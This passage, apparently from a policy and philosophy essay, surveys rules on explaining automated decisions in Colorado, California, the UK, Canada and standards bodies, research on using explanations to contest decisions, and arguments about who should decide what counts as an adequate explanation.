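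| When the system counts as an influence (6.1) | Presumed if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision agreed with it | No presumption based on agreement, and no duties for tools that apply fixed criteria set by people |
| Sources of data (7.6) | The name of every source, including those behind a data broker | Categories of source, or at least only the direct supplier |
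| Scores (8.3) | The person's actual score, ranking or prediction, if she asks | Only the categories of data behind it |
| Data that others hold (8.3 and 8.4) | A list of every company holding the data, within 15 days | Only the direct supplier, within 45 days |
| Human review (8.7) | More detailed requirements than the Chamber finds in the act | A trained reviewer with authority to override the decision |

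The Chamber argues that the presumption about influence confuses correlation with causation, since a recruiter may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. That can happen, but deployers hold the evidence of any independent review and can use it to rebut the presumption. A rejected applicant could hardly prove that the recruiter had relied on the score. The Chamber's proposed exemption for fixed criteria could also be wide. A landlord who used the scoring rule from the loan example, with weights and a pass mark set by a person, might owe refused tenants nothing under the act, even though the rule alone had decided the outcome.

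The Chamber's argument about sources is weaker. The act requires disclosure of the "types, categories, and sources of personal data", and the Chamber reasons that nobody would need categories if companies had to name every source. But these are categories of data, so a letter can usefully say both that the landlord considered criminal records and which database supplied them. The practical objection is more convincing, because a small landlord may be unable to find out where a broker got its data.

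On human review, the Chamber says the act requires only that reviewers have training and authority. The bill as introduced also required them to consider the available primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the system's output, and have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, proposed in September that companies should be able to refuse to review some high-volume decisions, such as rejected job or credit card applications, if the decision letter clearly states the criteria. Companies could then explain a decision instead of reconsidering it, even if the applicant found an error.

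Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. In July, before the first draft, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked the department to cover more kinds of decision, clarify what counts as an adverse outcome, give specific guidance on disclosing data, and require risk assessments before anyone uses a system. The rule on naming sources gives them some of that guidance, but the Chamber wants to weaken it more than most of the other rules. Risk assessments were a harder request because the legislature had just dropped mandatory impact assessments and risk-management programmes from the 2024 law, as the law firm Davis Polk points out in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*.

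At the October hearing, Kara Williams of EPIC said that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Employers could do so by recording an independent review for every rejection to rebut the presumption about influence. Deployers may also withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they are doing so. In the EU, by contrast, a court or authority decides how much a company can keep secret.

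Both sides could influence the text, but businesses seem to have got more of what they asked for. The American Financial Services Association thanked the department for several changes after its informal comments in July, and Crenshaw acknowledged "constructive revisions" in October. This impression comes only from the groups' own statements, and a group that won one point may not mention it while arguing about another.

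### The lawsuit and the final rules

The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over Colorado's 2024 law. Enforcement was still suspended on 8 October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). It is unclear how much this matters for the new act, because the legislature has since replaced the law xAI challenged, and companies have no duties under the replacement until January.

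The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. Crenshaw expected them only shortly before that date, so companies were preparing from a draft. Once the act applies, only the attorney general can enforce it directly, since it gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be corrected, he must give the company 60 days to correct it before going to court.

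### California starts on the same day

California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027. The state's privacy agency wrote them under an existing privacy law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's act and identifies scope as the main difference. California's rules apply only to businesses with annual revenue above about 28 million dollars, data on at least 100,000 people or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data. Colorado's act has no size limit and covers non-profit organisations, insurance and public benefits.

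The two states also treat human involvement differently. California's rules cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's rules apply even if the output only helped someone decide, as long as it affected the result. Suppose a recruiter studies an applicant's score and CV and could overrule the score, but rejects her largely because of it. The applicant would be owed an explanation in Colorado but not in California.

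| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | A short notice that the company uses a system, which can be a public posting | A detailed notice of how the system works, what data affects it and what happens if the person opts out |
| After an adverse decision | A letter sent automatically | Information if the person asks |
| Content | The decision, the system's role and, under the draft rules, the principal reasons | How the system processed the person's data, including its parameters, the output and how the company used it |
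| A human alternative | Reconsideration, where commercially reasonable | An opt-out or an appeal to a person, with exceptions |

Unlike a refusal letter, California's notice reaches people while they can still avoid the system. But they cannot know then which factor will count against them, and most will have little reason to read the notice closely. After a refusal, applicants have to know that they can ask for an explanation, and the answer may be too technical for them if it consists mainly of parameters. Colorado's list of reasons is easier to read but can leave out how the system combined them.

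A company that operates in both states cannot send everyone the Colorado letter, because Californians also have a right to the earlier notice. The California notice would not be enough for a refused applicant in Colorado either. Each state has made its own requirements more certain, and companies will probably combine them into longer documents that suit neither state's readers especially well.

### British guidance and Canadian supervision

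The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a more flexible approach. In 2020, it published *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, after a public consultation and two citizens' juries. The guidance describes six types of explanation:

| Type | What it tells the affected person |
|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision |
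| Responsibility | Who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | What data the organisation used, and how |
| Fairness | How it tried to avoid bias, and whether it treated her equitably |
| Safety and performance | How it made the system accurate, reliable and secure |
| Impact | How it considered the effects on her and on society |

The ICO suggests that in most cases organisations start by explaining rationale and responsibility, then choose among the other types of explanation based on the sector, the possible harm, the data, the urgency and the audience. For example, a hospital might prioritise explanations of safety, while an employer might prioritise explanations of fairness.

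This could answer some questions that a list of reasons ignores. Participants in the study by Schmude and colleagues, for example, wanted to know who is responsible for a system. But all four statements about the refused loan applicant belong under "rationale", and the guidance doesn't determine which one she should get, so two lenders could follow it carefully and send quite different letters. The guidance is also not binding in itself, and the ICO put it under review after Parliament changed data protection law in 2025.

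Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), will apply its Guideline E-23 on the risks of models, including AI, to federally regulated banks and insurers from May 2027. Institutions must manage each model according to its risk, so a model that prices mortgages needs closer review than one that sorts internal mail. The guideline is meant to keep institutions sound, and for that purpose the bank's own reviewers and the supervisor most need to understand a model. A bank could satisfy them with a thorough technical file and still send its customers an uninformative letter.

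### Who writes technical standards

In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC TS 6254, which describes methods of explaining machine-learning systems and how those methods relate to the aims of different stakeholders. "TS" means technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or lacks the agreement needed for a full standard. TS 6254 can give a developer and a customer a shared vocabulary for a contract, but it does not specify what explanation a particular applicant should receive.

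For the AI Act, the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write European standards, including some on transparency. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. That presumption gives companies more certainty than ISO's specification or the ICO's guidance, and makes it more important who wrote the standard.

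| Text | Who writes it | Who can comment or vote | Free to read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | CFPB | Anyone can comment on proposals | Yes |
| Colorado's rules | Attorney general's department | Anyone can comment | Yes |
| California's rules | State privacy agency | Anyone can comment | Yes |
| UK guidance | ICO and Alan Turing Institute | Anyone could answer the consultation | Yes |
| Guideline E-23 | OSFI | Anyone could comment on the draft | Yes |
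| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Experts nominated mainly by national standards bodies | National bodies vote | Only the scope and definitions |
| European AI standards | Experts in a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC | National bodies vote, and the public can comment on drafts through them | Usually for sale |

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* invites any member of the public to comment for free and promises to post the comments online. Thornhill's eight pages went into the same record as the Chamber's submission. But there were three deadlines between July and October, and the interim draft appeared only twenty days before the last one. This schedule is probably harder to follow for a person who has just lost a flat than for the Chamber and EPIC, which have staff to do it.

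Standards work demands much more, because experts spend years on drafts and meetings, and they or their employers usually pay for their time and travel. Large companies can afford this more easily than a tenants' association. The EU supports some organisations that represent consumers, workers and small firms in European standards work, but these organisations have no vote on the final text. Anyone checking whether a company has followed a standard may also have to buy it. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest can require the Commission to disclose harmonised standards on request, because they are part of EU law, but ISO's specification is not part of EU law.

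There is a good argument for leaving methods to experts, because few members of the public could say how to test whether an attribution is faithful. The argument is weaker for deciding which reasons an applicant should hear, since that depends on what the explanation is for. European standards will leave much of that decision open. Suppliers that follow them are presumed to comply with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include telling deployers how to interpret the output, but the presumption does not cover the right to an explanation in Article 86. A supplier could therefore follow the standard in full, and the deployer would still have to work out what to tell an applicant it refused.

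## Whether an affected person can use an explanation to contest a decision

A deployer deciding what to tell a refused applicant could start with what the applicant may want to do with the explanation. If she thinks the decision was wrong and wants it reversed, an explanation is adequate only if it helps her argue for a reversal. This test is demanding because an explanation can be faithful, easy to read and lawful, and still contain nothing she could use in an appeal.

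Technical research has paid far more attention to recourse than to contestation, which Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) present as its counterpart in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she was a bad risk, while one who contests the decision believes she was a good risk. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that these aims require different information. Recourse depends on factors she can change, such as her savings, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns factors she can't easily change, such as her age or race. A single counterfactual is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

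They also distinguish evidence good enough to make the lender look at a case again from evidence good enough to make it change its decision. Huang and Grote judge explanations by the first, lower standard, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether explanations meet the higher one.

### What counts as a correct decision

Freiesleben and colleagues start from what the lender is trying to find out. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she would not. The lender cannot observe y, so it estimates her chance of repaying from her data, x, and approves her if that chance is above a threshold τ that it has chosen. They distinguish three decisions:

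- The normatively correct decision is to approve her if she would in fact repay (y = 1).
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true chance that someone with her data repays.
- The actual decision is to approve her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data in the lender's file.

Suppose the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 85% of people with the applicant's true data repay. Approving her is then the epistemically correct decision. If the model estimates her chance at only 70%, the lender refuses her by mistake. But the refusal is still normatively correct if she would have lost her job a month later and defaulted.

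These definitions lead to four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds at the top:

| Level | What the person can show | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision was wrong about her, because she would have repaid | Facts the lender neglected |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision was wrong given her true data | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
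| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about her or someone with similar data | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with common sense |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or someone with similar data | LIME, combined with common sense |

Only the upper two levels give the lender a reason to reverse its decision. Most models misjudge some applicants, so an error in a similar case does not show whether this applicant was a good risk.

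### Why an odd explanation is not enough

Many researchers have hoped that people could spot mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in a public set of German credit records. Their model refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382, even though asking for slightly more money should not make her a better risk.

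Yet she can conclude only that the model is wrong about one of the two amounts. Similar applications should get the same decision, but the lender can reply that it should have refused both.

The example is also extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues used a decision tree with no depth limit and reported the refused applicant whose counterfactual was closest. The tree classified 68% of borrowers correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%. The example illustrates the logic but does not show how often such oddities occur.

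They make the same point about two other methods, LIME and Anchors, with a small artificial model. LIME fits a simple model around one case, and Anchors looks for a rule that is enough to produce the same decision in nearly all similar cases. In the example, each person has a single value x between 0 and 1, which is her true chance of repaying, and the lender should approve people above 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x when x is above it, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. The table adapts their three cases.

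| Method | What it reveals | Common-sense objection | Where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The model refuses someone at 0.20 but would approve her at 0.26 | Such similar people should get the same decision | At 0.26, where it should refuse too |
| LIME | Around someone at 0.60, the estimate falls as x rises | A better borrower should not get a lower estimate | In its estimate (0.80 instead of 0.60), though everyone nearby gets the right decision |
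| Anchors | The model approves someone at 0.55 because it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 | It should refuse people below 0.5 | Just below 0.5 |

The objection is sound in every row, but the decision about the person is still correct. In real cases, the objection may be mistaken. For example, a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income may come from irregular work.

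However, the argument about Anchors has a gap. The person at 0.55 only falls outside the rule that the lender should refuse people below 0.5. If a refused applicant falls inside a sound rule about whom the lender should approve, the refusal is wrong, which is a stronger conclusion than Freiesleben and colleagues allow. But the applicant could show this from the rule and her own records, so the explanation method would still have added little.

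The counterfactual about the slightly larger loan meets Huang and Grote's lower standard fairly well. It gives someone at the bank a good reason to review the applicant's file, though it would not prove that she deserved the money.

### Equally good models that disagree

A developer could usually have trained many other models that perform about as well as the one in use, for example by starting from a different random number. If some of those models would approve an applicant whom the lender's model refused, the lender may have no good reason to prefer its own model. Suppose 70 out of 100 such models refuse her and 30 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the data about her are accurate, this chance is at least the smaller of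 the two shares.

This result can't establish that the refusal was probably wrong, because the smaller share is never more than half. It also measures how reliable the lender's way of choosing models is in her case, rather than whether this refusal was a mistake. If 90 of the 100 models would have approved her and the lender used one of the other ten, the guaranteed chance of error falls to 10%, even though her complaint is stronger. Disagreement between models is a strong reason to have a person review the case, but the reviewer will need other evidence to decide it.

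The applicant also cannot discover the disagreement herself, because the developer has to train the other models. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) recommend that suppliers train these models and tell deployers how much they disagree about each person. They read the AI Act's accuracy rules as support for such reports. The deployer could then decide whether the output was reliable enough to use, but the applicant would learn of the disagreement only if the deployer told her. Freiesleben and colleagues want her to be told directly.

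Serious disagreement between similarly accurate models may be less common than the theory allows. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) compared such models of the risk that prison inmates will reoffend, and found that they agreed much more than the worst case would suggest. The paper proposes giving each inmate the lowest score from any of these models, which settles disagreements in the inmate's favour without anyone having to contest a decision. A lender could similarly approve everyone whom at least one good model approves, but it would approve more people as it trained more models, and would have to accept the extra defaults.

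### Wrong data

Lenders' files can contain duplicate entries, an outdated job, or a court judgment against someone else with the same name. If an applicant can prove the correct data, and the lender's own model would have approved her on that data, Freiesleben and colleagues consider the refusal epistemically contestable. The lender can hardly disagree without questioning the model it used to refuse her.

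The applicant in the loan example scored 3, and the pass mark was 12. Her file showed two late payments, each of which lowered her score by 5 points. If one of them never happened, her corrected score is 8, and she is still refused. If neither happened, her score is 13, and she is approved. The lender should correct its file in both cases, but removing only one false late payment does not overturn the decision.

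Some errors may also change the decision only in combination. Suppose one late payment was false and the lender had recorded her income as 30,000 euros when it was 40,000. Correcting only the income gives 16 − 10 + 1 = 7, and correcting only the late payment gives 8. Correcting both gives 16 − 5 + 1 = 12, so she should have had the loan. A lender that checked each error separately would conclude that neither mattered.

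An explanation may help an affected person find an error, but only if it happens to mention the incorrect entry. Huang and Grote give the example of a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. They suggest that the bank simply ask people to confirm their records. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people run corrected values through the model, because someone who finds an error still needs to know whether it changed the decision.

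### Facts the model ignores

A decision that fits the data given to a model can still be wrong in light of other evidence. For example, if software flags a student's essay for cheating, she might produce handwritten notes or earlier drafts. A professor would take these into account, but the software has no input for them. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, and argue that decision-makers should accept it because beliefs should rest on all the available evidence.

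They support this with a proof that ideal models make no more normatively incorrect decisions, on average, when they use more evidence. The proof works for a threshold of 50% but not for every threshold. Suppose again that the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment. Of the people with certain data, 85% repay, so the lender approves them all and is wrong about 15%. New evidence divides them into two equal groups, in which 75% and 95% repay. The lender now refuses everyone in the first group, although 75% of them would have repaid, and is wrong about 40% of all the people. The lender still gains if a default costs it four times as much as losing a good customer, which is the ratio that justifies an 80% threshold. More evidence can therefore help the lender while increasing the number of people who receive the wrong decision.

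Facts left out of the scoring may still be the best evidence available to someone with a good case, but nobody can calculate how much they should count. The loan applicant needs nine more points, and if she shows that she paid late because she was in hospital, the scoring rule assigns no points for that. She has to persuade the lender that her illness makes the late payments a poor guide to whether she will repay, and the outcome will depend on negotiation.

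An explanation can help a person contest a decision by showing which fact to bring up. In an invented example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that it would not have done so if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, which can cause fatigue. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron, so the usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue does not apply to him. This counterfactual explanation is useful to him because he knows about his condition and understands why it matters, which many patients would not.

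### Whose standards the lender has to meet

In all these arguments, the applicant appeals to the lender's own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this limit. By a "normatively correct" decision, they mean only one that fits the decision-maker's aims, which may be bad. The approach has a practical advantage, because people settle most disputes by negotiation, and a lender that wants customers who repay has a reason to listen to an applicant who can show that she will.

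But it gives her no way to challenge the standards themselves. If the lender demands a 95% chance of repayment, someone with a 90% chance has no epistemic grounds to contest a refusal, however unreasonable she finds the threshold. If people who have recently moved default more often, she cannot object on those grounds to the rule counting years at an address, even if those who move most are poor tenants with little choice. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, such as discrimination, but leave these to research on fairness.

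Counterfactuals are more useful in such disputes. If an employer would have interviewed a candidate had she been white, the decision was wrong because it depended on her race, and she does not have to prove that she would have been good at the job. Huang and Grote argue that she should be able to rely on this counterfactual even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have got her the interview.

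An employer might never show a rejected applicant the counterfactual that would reveal discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman who would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a Black man, but would have been accepted as a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to check combinations of characteristics as well as each one separately. If each characteristic has only one alternative value, there are seven possible changes to check for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

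### Letting people test their own cases

Huang and Grote propose that affected people choose the counterfactuals themselves. A rejected job applicant could submit a limited number of altered versions of her application and see what the model would have decided for each. This would stop the employer from showing her only the counterfactuals that suit it. She could also use what only she knows, for example to check her suspicion that a personality test penalised her for an illness.

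In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) develops a similar idea in more detail. People would have 30 days to request access to the version of the model that decided their case, and could run up to 50 tests on it. In one invented example, hiring software gives a 58-year-old woman a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she tests the model with her graduation year changed from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This would not prove age discrimination, but the employer would have to justify the difference.

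Stewart also reviewed 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had ended. Claimants who had obtained some evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those who had none succeeded in 1 of 11. Among those with evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Four claimants had a detailed explanation but no such evidence, and all four lost.

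These figures are a weak basis for predicting what the new right would achieve. Stewart acknowledges that the pattern almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, since lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove. One person classified all the cases, and counted a claimant as having partial access if she could make specific, testable claims about the system, a criterion that partly measures the strength of her case.

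Deployers are likely to raise several objections:

- *Trade secrets.* Enough answers can let someone reconstruct a model. A limit of 50 tests may protect a complex model but not a simple one. If the lender in the loan example returned scores, three tests would reveal all the weights, because the applicant could change one factor at a time.
- *Gaming.* Huang and Grote note that privileged people find it easier to adjust their applications to what a model rewards, so inequality could grow. The danger depends on the factor, since an applicant can give a misleading address more easily than she can erase a late payment.
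- *Privacy.* Answers from a model can expose information about the people in its training data. Known protections require a limit on the number of tests, which also reduces the chance of finding a real error.
- *Cost.* Stewart estimates the expense at less than a tenth of what it costs to deploy the system, partly because only about 4% of American consumers dispute their credit records each year. This is an analogy, and nobody has tried the scheme at scale.
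- *Double standards.* Applicants cannot run 50 tests on a human loan officer. Stewart replies that lawyers can cross-examine an officer, whereas a model cannot testify.

Companies could also cheat by recognising test applications and treating them more evenly than real ones, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart suggests that regulators carry out unannounced checks.

More basically, many people will not know what to test. Huang and Grote recommend case workers who understand the law, the field and the model, and Stewart suggests a standard set of 10 to 15 tests for discrimination. Case workers would add considerably to the cost. Freiesleben and colleagues, who also want people to be able to test a model, answer that if a decision-maker cannot help people contest a decision, it may be questionable whether the decision should be automated at all.

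### Explanation or justification

Someone who has tested the loan rule thoroughly still doesn't know why the lender considers it a good rule. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that borrowers need a justification as well as a technical explanation. It relies on an old distinction between how people reach a conclusion and how they defend it. We expect a judge to give legal reasons for her decision, not to tell us which neurons fired while she was making it. She can't simply say that an expert witness settled the matter, and the paper argues that a bank shouldn't be able to defend a decision just by citing a credit score. A justification would set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument from them to the decision.

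In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make a similar case using a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act. In their example, John donates blood because the service will test it for a disease he thinks he has. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test and put nobody at risk. Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are meant to give motivating reasons but only approximate the model, and don't give normative reasons either. On their view, a patient who is low in the queue for a kidney is owed a moral argument for the order of the queue, based on factors such as need, expected benefit and equal treatment.

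A justification would give the loan applicant a reason she could dispute. If the lender writes that people who moved recently default more often, she can ask for the figures or reply that she moved to take a permanent job.

The main objection is that the lender can write its justification afterwards, whatever actually produced the decision. Babic and colleagues accept that justifications usually come later and can be false. They compare this to an appeal, where judges assess the reasons a trial judge gave without investigating why she actually ruled as she did. But they make an exception for evidence that the trial judge took a bribe, and discrimination seems to call for the same exception. Suppose a model marks down one ethnic group, and the lender defends a refusal by pointing to the applicant's low income. Low income can be a good reason to refuse a loan. But if the lender approved other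 people with the same income and otherwise similar records, income was not the reason for this refusal, and the applicant could not tell that from the justification.

Another of their examples supports explanation more than they intend. They imagine an organ allocation system that is fair except that it disadvantages anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show, correctly, that understanding a system need not make people trust it. But patients can object to the rule about cars only if they know it exists, and a hospital could justify most patients' places in the queue without mentioning it.

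Automation would make misleading justifications easier to produce. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* suggests that language models could write "seemingly convincing" justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods. Because language models invent things, the paper proposes adding a layer of logical rules based on expert knowledge. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate moral reasoning. A bank that used such a system could at least ask it to defend the opposite decision as well. If both justifications were equally convincing, neither would be of much use to the applicant.

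A lender's justification would be harder to fake if it were tied to a faithful explanation. In the loan example, the lender would have to defend using income, late payments and years at address, and could not rely on anything the rule ignores. A lender that cited income while its model used ethnicity would fail this requirement, if someone could check the explanation. An applicant who can submit altered versions of her application could partly check it herself by changing only her ethnicity or something closely linked to it, such as her name.

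## What would make the choice legitimate

A loan applicant who wants a justification and a lender that offers a feature attribution disagree about what an adequate explanation is. Someone has to decide between them, and the losing side will be bound by the decision. There are at least five arguments about who has the right to decide.

| Factual premise | Moral premise | Who should therefore set the standard |
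|---|---|---|
| Affected people bear the consequences and need explanations to defend their interests | People should control what they need to defend their interests | Affected people |
| Most people cannot tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one | Only people who can recognise a good explanation should set the standard | Experts |
| Deployers and affected people judge decisions by different values | A rule that binds both sides must rest on reasons both could accept | A public authority that can give such reasons |
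| Organisations use AI systems to govern people | Those who govern must enable the community to check their right to do so | The political community, through its representatives |
| The deployer answers for the system and knows what explanations cost | Whoever carries the responsibility should make the decision | The deployer |

The factual premises are all at least partly true, so the dispute is mainly about the moral ones.

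### Affected people

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases the right on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to have a say in the rules, plan one's life around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* can do none of these, because nobody tells him what he is accused of or how the court works. In one of Vredenburgh's real examples, Washington, D.C. used a scoring model in deciding which teachers to dismiss, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

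Vredenburgh argues that an interest supports a right only if the interest is important, widespread and under threat, the right protects it better than the alternatives would, and the burden of the right is tolerable. She thinks the interest in informed self-advocacy meets these conditions in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods.

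The explanations she has in mind differ from those in the loan example. To have a say and hold lenders to account, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need to know what generally causes people to repay their loans, which is a fact about the world rather than the model. Acting on that knowledge makes an applicant a better borrower, while acting on a counterfactual may only improve their score.

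Evidence without reasons is often useless to non-experts. In one of Vredenburgh's cases, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. He had bipolar disorder, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the federal regulator, but most applicants would not have known what to do with the same evidence.

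All this supports a right to receive explanations, but it doesn't show that the recipients should decide what counts as a good one. A patient has the greatest interest in a correct diagnosis, but that doesn't entitle her to define the disease. Affected people also disagree with one another. Suppose that of 100 refused applicants, 80 want a single tip on how to qualify next time, while 20 have errors in their files and need a full list of reasons. A majority vote would produce the single tip, and the 20 wouldn't get the list they need.

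Vredenburgh's theory leads to a different answer, because it requires that a rule be justifiable to each person. Someone who loses a loan through an error nobody noticed has a more serious complaint than someone who has to read a longer letter, so the 20 should get their list. But then someone has to judge how strong people's complaints are, and the standard depends on that judgment.

Her best reply is that self-advocacy includes a say in the rules, since people usually know their own interests better than officials do. She thinks people have a claim to an equal chance of influencing decisions in public institutions, but in private ones they can generally claim only that decision-makers take their interests into account. So even on her view, affected people are entitled to a voice rather than the final word, and they have a weaker claim against a bank than against a welfare office.

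An explanation simple enough for most people to use may be inaccurate, and tailoring one to each person is expensive. Vredenburgh therefore proposes explaining the rules at a high level and giving people free access to experts who can help them apply those rules to their own cases. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. Free access to experts would help with this, but claimants would then depend on the experts' judgement.

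### Experts

Experts have a good claim to decide whether an explanation is faithful. Even doctors often fail to notice when an AI system's explanation reveals a fault, and a refused applicant usually lacks the access to the model and the skill needed to test one. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, discusses Durán and Jongsma's further argument that an appealing heatmap gives viewers no reason to believe that it describes the model unless the tool that produced it is trustworthy. Checking the tool requires another method, which someone must also check, and so on.

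Buijsman doubts that the regress begins. An examiner can run the model to confirm, for example, that a counterfactual correctly states a change that would alter the output. But this takes access to the model and some technical skill, so his reply still leaves the check to experts.

It is much less clear why experts should choose between faithful explanations. Knowledge alone does not give anyone the right to decide for others. Lazar (2022) points out in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. An expert could reply that a legislature that prescribes a misleading form of explanation also does harm. That is a good argument for letting experts veto unfaithful explanations, since refused applicants gain nothing from being misled, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the four faithful statements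 in the loan example.

Robbins (2019) argued in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that if experts know which reasons are acceptable, they can write those reasons into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Buijsman replies that we can tell whether someone drives well without being able to write down how to drive. This reply is convincing for driving and recognising cats, but less so for welfare and credit, where legislatures and lenders wrote down their criteria long before they had machine learning.

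### Reasons that everyone could accept

If neither side's standards should automatically prevail, a public authority could look for standards that both sides share. This is the idea of public reason, associated with the philosopher John Rawls. On this view, rules that bind everyone must rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, even though they disagree about religion and morality. For instance, a government may not ban something merely because one church considers it sinful, even if the church is right.

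Some philosophers have extended this idea to automated decisions. Suppose a bank defends refusing a loan by saying its model has predicted defaults well, and the applicant replies that a correlation is no reason to refuse anyone. Giving reasons becomes a formality if the bank's standards always win, but if the applicant's always do, anyone can block a sound decision by setting unusual standards. The bank should therefore defend its system by appealing to principles such as equal treatment and to widely accepted science. The same requirement applies to complaints. If a landlord used to favour tenants of his own religion and a new scoring system treats everyone alike, the tenants he favoured have lost an advantage, but they have no grounds for complaint that others must accept.

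But shared principles are vague. Equal treatment rules out using one baseline for men and another for women, but it does not settle whether the lender should compare everyone with the average applicant or with those who only just qualified. Reasonable citizens could accept either. A defender of public reason can reply that a legislature may choose between acceptable options by a fair procedure. That is sensible, but the choice's authority then comes from the procedure and the people who authorised it.

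### Explanations owed to the whole community

Lazar argues that explanations are owed mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person a decision affects. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Such power threatens their freedom and equality even when someone uses it well. To be legitimate, those who govern must therefore follow proper procedures and have the right to govern, as well as pursue good ends.

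Lazar adds that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to establish whether those exercising power meet these conditions. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter wardens by a secret computerised lottery and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. Lazar argues that if the warden can't prove the appointment, the order gives you no reason to obey, even though the lottery did select this person. The town failed to give the warden authority because it made the appointment in secret.

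An adequate explanation tells citizens which rules an organisation applies, what data it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, who made the important choices and who authorised them. Citizens do not need a technical account of every output. A justification alone is not enough, because it can show that a decision was right without showing how anyone reached it. If publishing the details would help people cheat, officials can explain the system to elected representatives in confidence.

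A parliamentary committee could be satisfied with a welfare system while a claimant still doesn't know which entry in her file is wrong. Lazar doesn't deny that she may have rights of her own, and he describes his argument as complementary to Vredenburgh's. Their arguments therefore support different documents, one explaining the system to the public and one explaining the claimant's case to her.

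### The deployer

Only the deployer knows how long an explanation takes to produce, which details could expose other customers' data, and how people have tried to game the system. If its letter turns out to be false, it may have to defend the letter in court.

But responsibility for meeting a standard is a poor reason to let an organisation set it. An organisation is accountable only if someone else can find its account inadequate, and a bank that sets its own standard can always meet it. That standard would then include the opportunities for self-serving choices that Bordt and colleagues found.

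The bank might reply that customers accepted its terms and can go elsewhere if they dislike its letters. Lazar answers that consent carries little weight when people have no reasonable alternative, and that someone who shares her data also enables companies to draw conclusions about others who never agreed to anything. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, argue that informed consent isn't complete once a customer has agreed, especially when a company later uses the data for another purpose. On their account, a business that relies on consent owes its customers explanations.

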